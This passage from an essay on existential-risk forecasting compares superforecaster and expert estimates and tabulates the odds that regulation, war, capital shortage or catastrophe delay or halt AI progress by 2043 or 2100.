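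The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is unusually concerned with global catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that people who gave high odds for one kind of disaster also tended to give high odds for the others. This suggests that part of each estimate reflects how pessimistic the forecaster is in general, but it doesn't show that the disasters would happen together.

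Estimates of very small probabilities are especially unreliable. Members of the public gave estimates of the chance of extinction that were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but the difference between estimates of 0.07% and 0.5% still isn't very informative.

### The six obstacles compared

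The AI percentages below come from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders and assume rapid AI progress. A delay means that transformative AGI does not arrive by 2043. The probability they give that it does not arrive by 2100 is used as a proxy for the probability that the field stops.

| Obstacle | Delay | Field stop | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 30% for AI | 10% for AI | No estimate; very unlikely |
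| Capital shortage | 5% for AI, from depression | 2% for AI | No estimate; very unlikely |
| Mass backlash | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | No estimate; very unlikely |
| Worldwide ban | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | No estimate; very unlikely |
| War | 30% for AI, including nuclear war | 10% for AI | No estimate; unlikely without a global catastrophe |
| Global catastrophe | 10% for AI, from pandemics alone | 5% for AI, from pandemics alone | No direct estimate; probably below 9–20% by 2100 |

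The essay gives no separate probabilities for backlash or a worldwide ban because it counts both under regulation. A ban is only one form of regulation, so if the essay is right, the chance that a ban stops AI until 2100 should be below 10%. For other technologies there are only past cases, which do not give a probability for the next case.

The range for a global catastrophe comes from the tournament, where the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that by 2100 some catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the median expert gave 20%. A disaster that halted progress for decades would probably have to be at least that deadly, so these figures are a rough ceiling on the chance of such a halt. Research could continue after many such disasters. If one in five of them halted progress, for example, the chance of a halt by 2100 would be about 2–4%.

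The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. The chance of a halt to technological progress could be lower than these figures, because the largest part of the superforecasters' extinction risk came from AI, and AI systems that outlived humanity might go on developing technology.
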